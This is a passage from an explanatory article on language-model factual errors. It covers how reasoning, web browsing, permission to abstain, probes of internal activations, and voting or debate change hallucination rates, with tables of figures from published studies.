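Errors probably cluster in the harder conversations, which would make the true share lower. Many of the errors would also be minor, since only 4.8% of responses contained a major one.

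### More reasoning

The Terra result shows that one model's error rate can depend heavily on how long it reasons, but not why. Reasoning could lead the model to a fact it would not have recalled directly, or help it reject a wrong answer before giving it. It could also make the model less sure, so that it declines to answer. Declining lowers the error rate without adding a right answer. If Terra's errors on 100 questions fell from about 17 to about 4, anywhere from none to all of the 13 avoided errors could have become right answers.

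Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with filler text gives clearer evidence on this point because they counted correct answers. In it, extra computation alone helped Gemini 2.5 Flash state facts it had stored.

But reasoning isn't always an advantage. In OpenAI's data from real conversations, o3, which reasoned before answering, made incorrect claims at almost the same rate as GPT-4o, which did not. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

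Comparisons within one model also give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's exam score, but Li and colleagues found that they lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on medical images. That score may have dropped because a model that misreads an image at the start might reason carefully from the mistake.

### Access to search

Search gives a model information it may never have stored. OpenAI tested several models with and without browsing on prompts that call for long factual answers. The prompts came from LongFact, which covers general concepts and specific objects such as places or events, and FActScore, which consists of requests for biographies. The table shows the percentage of incorrect claims for o3 and for GPT-5 with reasoning.

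| Test | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | GPT-5, no browsing | GPT-5, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (LongFact) | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Specific objects (LongFact) | 7.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 24.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Browsing helped most with biographies, cutting both models' error rates by about three-quarters, compared with a quarter to a third on concepts. This fits the argument about rare facts, since far fewer documents cover a minor scientist's career than a well-known concept.

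Search also narrowed the gap between the models, from 20.5 percentage points to 4.7 on biographies. Even so, o3 with browsing made more errors on every test than GPT-5 without it. Besides finding a page, a model has to choose good sources, read them correctly and avoid adding claims of its own.

These error rates do not show how many correct claims each response contained, so a model could have lowered its rate by leaving out doubtful details. That is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5's lead over o3, because the two models made similar numbers of correct claims in the conversation data.

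GPT-5 with browsing had an error rate of 1.0% or less on all three tests but 4.5% in real conversations. The rate may be higher in conversations because users ask about many things that are harder to look up than a biography, and because a model that can browse may answer without browsing.

### Permission to decline

Telling a model that it may decline to answer can remove errors. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of 50 questions, some that the models could answer and some that they should have declined. When told to abstain if evidence was missing, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered a question they should have declined, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 6% of the time.

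The two GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. If the scoring rule takes off one point for a wrong answer, withholding a right answer lowers the score as much as preventing a wrong one raises it. An instruction that leads a model to withhold ten right answers therefore improves the score only if it prevents more than ten wrong ones.

The same study gave the models 100 TruthfulQA questions without any supporting evidence and counted every answer as a hallucination. Even the correct answer that nothing in particular happens when you smash a mirror would have been marked wrong. The test measures whether a model follows an instruction to rely on supplied evidence, which is useful in a legal or medical search tool but differs from truthfulness.

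In TruthfulQA's original experiments, Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 several prompts, including one that encouraged true answers and one that encouraged false ones. The prompts had a large effect on how often the model was truthful, but not on how often its answers were both true and informative. The prompt that encouraged true answers mostly made the model more cautious, replacing false answers with evasive ones.

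### Knowledge that a model holds but does not state

A model can decline at the right times only if something in it distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Larger models gave fairly well calibrated estimates on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when these were suitably formatted. Models' estimates for their own answers also became more useful when they were first shown several of their other answers.

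Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer to a question, whether they would know it. The predictions worked well on questions like those in training and partly generalized to other tasks, but were less well calibrated there. This may be why a model can tell what it knows from what it is guessing on one test and still be overconfident on another.

Later researchers looked inside the models instead of asking them. As a model reads a question and a proposed answer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these for many answers that they already know to be right or wrong, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A typical probe computes

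$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the labeled examples. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information related to whether the answer is right.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to compare what models store with what they say. They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often the right one got the higher score:

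$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the probability the model gives to the words of the answer, which reflects what it is likely to say, or from a probe of its activations. Suppose a question has one right answer and four plausible wrong ones. If the word probabilities put the right answer above two of the wrong ones, $K$ is 0.5. If the probe puts it above all four, $K$ is 1. The difference between these two values is hidden knowledge.

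Across three open models, the internal measure was on average 40% higher than the external one, in relative terms. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Voting could not recover such an answer, nor could a debate in which agents only choose among answers already given.

But a probe does not show that the model could have given the answer, because it scores candidates that the researchers supply, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. Many people who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan would pick it out of a list.

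The probe also learns from labeled answers, so it may use clues that have little to do with the fact in question, such as whether an answer is the right type of thing or a familiar name. Testing the probe on different kinds of facts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If popular belief is correct in the training examples, the probe may even learn to detect what people commonly say instead of what is true. Questions about myths would be a good way to tell which it has learned.

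A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

The filler experiment with Gemini avoids most of these problems, because the model itself wrote the extra right answers and no one trained a probe. The effect was smaller, a rise of 5.6 percentage points, but a user could benefit from it.

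### What a gain from a procedure proves

If voting, searching or debating makes a model more accurate, the added accuracy may have come from the procedure or may already have been in the model, depending on what the procedure did.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets the same 50 right every time. On another 20, it gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. It guesses on the last 30 and is always wrong. The table shows the expected results of different procedures.

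| Procedure | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| A vote among a very large number of answers | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| One answer, declining the 30 it knows nothing about | 62 | 8 | 30 |
| One answer, with a search that settles 20 of those 30 | 82 | 18 | 0 |

The vote adds eight right answers without any new information, which is possible only because the model was already most likely to give the right answer on those 20 questions. The gain is therefore evidence that the model had the knowledge but expressed it unreliably, rather than evidence that it lacked accuracy.

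A drop in accuracy from voting doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge either. If the right answer came up only 40% of the time on the same 20 questions, the model would still produce it fairly often, but it would lose a very large vote.

Search is different because the new right answers depend on outside information, so a correct answer given only after reading a page doesn't show that the model had stored the fact. The result still depends partly on the model's own ability, since o3 makes errors even with browsing. Abstention adds no right answers. In the table, it makes the model much safer to rely on, but the model still answers only 62 questions correctly.

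More reasoning can improve accuracy in several ways at once. A math problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so the model can work out an answer it never stored. For a question about someone's birthday, reasoning can only help the model recall the date, use related facts, or detect that it lacks the answer.

Debate is the hardest method to classify because agents can vote by revising their answers, check each other's steps, and share facts. When copies of one model debate without search, every fact they exchange comes from the same training. If their accuracy on these facts improves, either the model must already have stored something that pointed to the right answer, or the agents were lucky.

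Gains from a procedure support a limited version of the claim that accuracy is not built into a model. A model has no single score, and a figure such as Terra's 16.7% means little without the effort setting that produced it. These gains do not show that accuracy depends only on the procedure. If it did, the same procedure should bring different models to about the same level. But in the experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues, no amount of voting or debate brought the 8-billion-parameter Llama up to the score of one answer from the 70-billion-parameter version.
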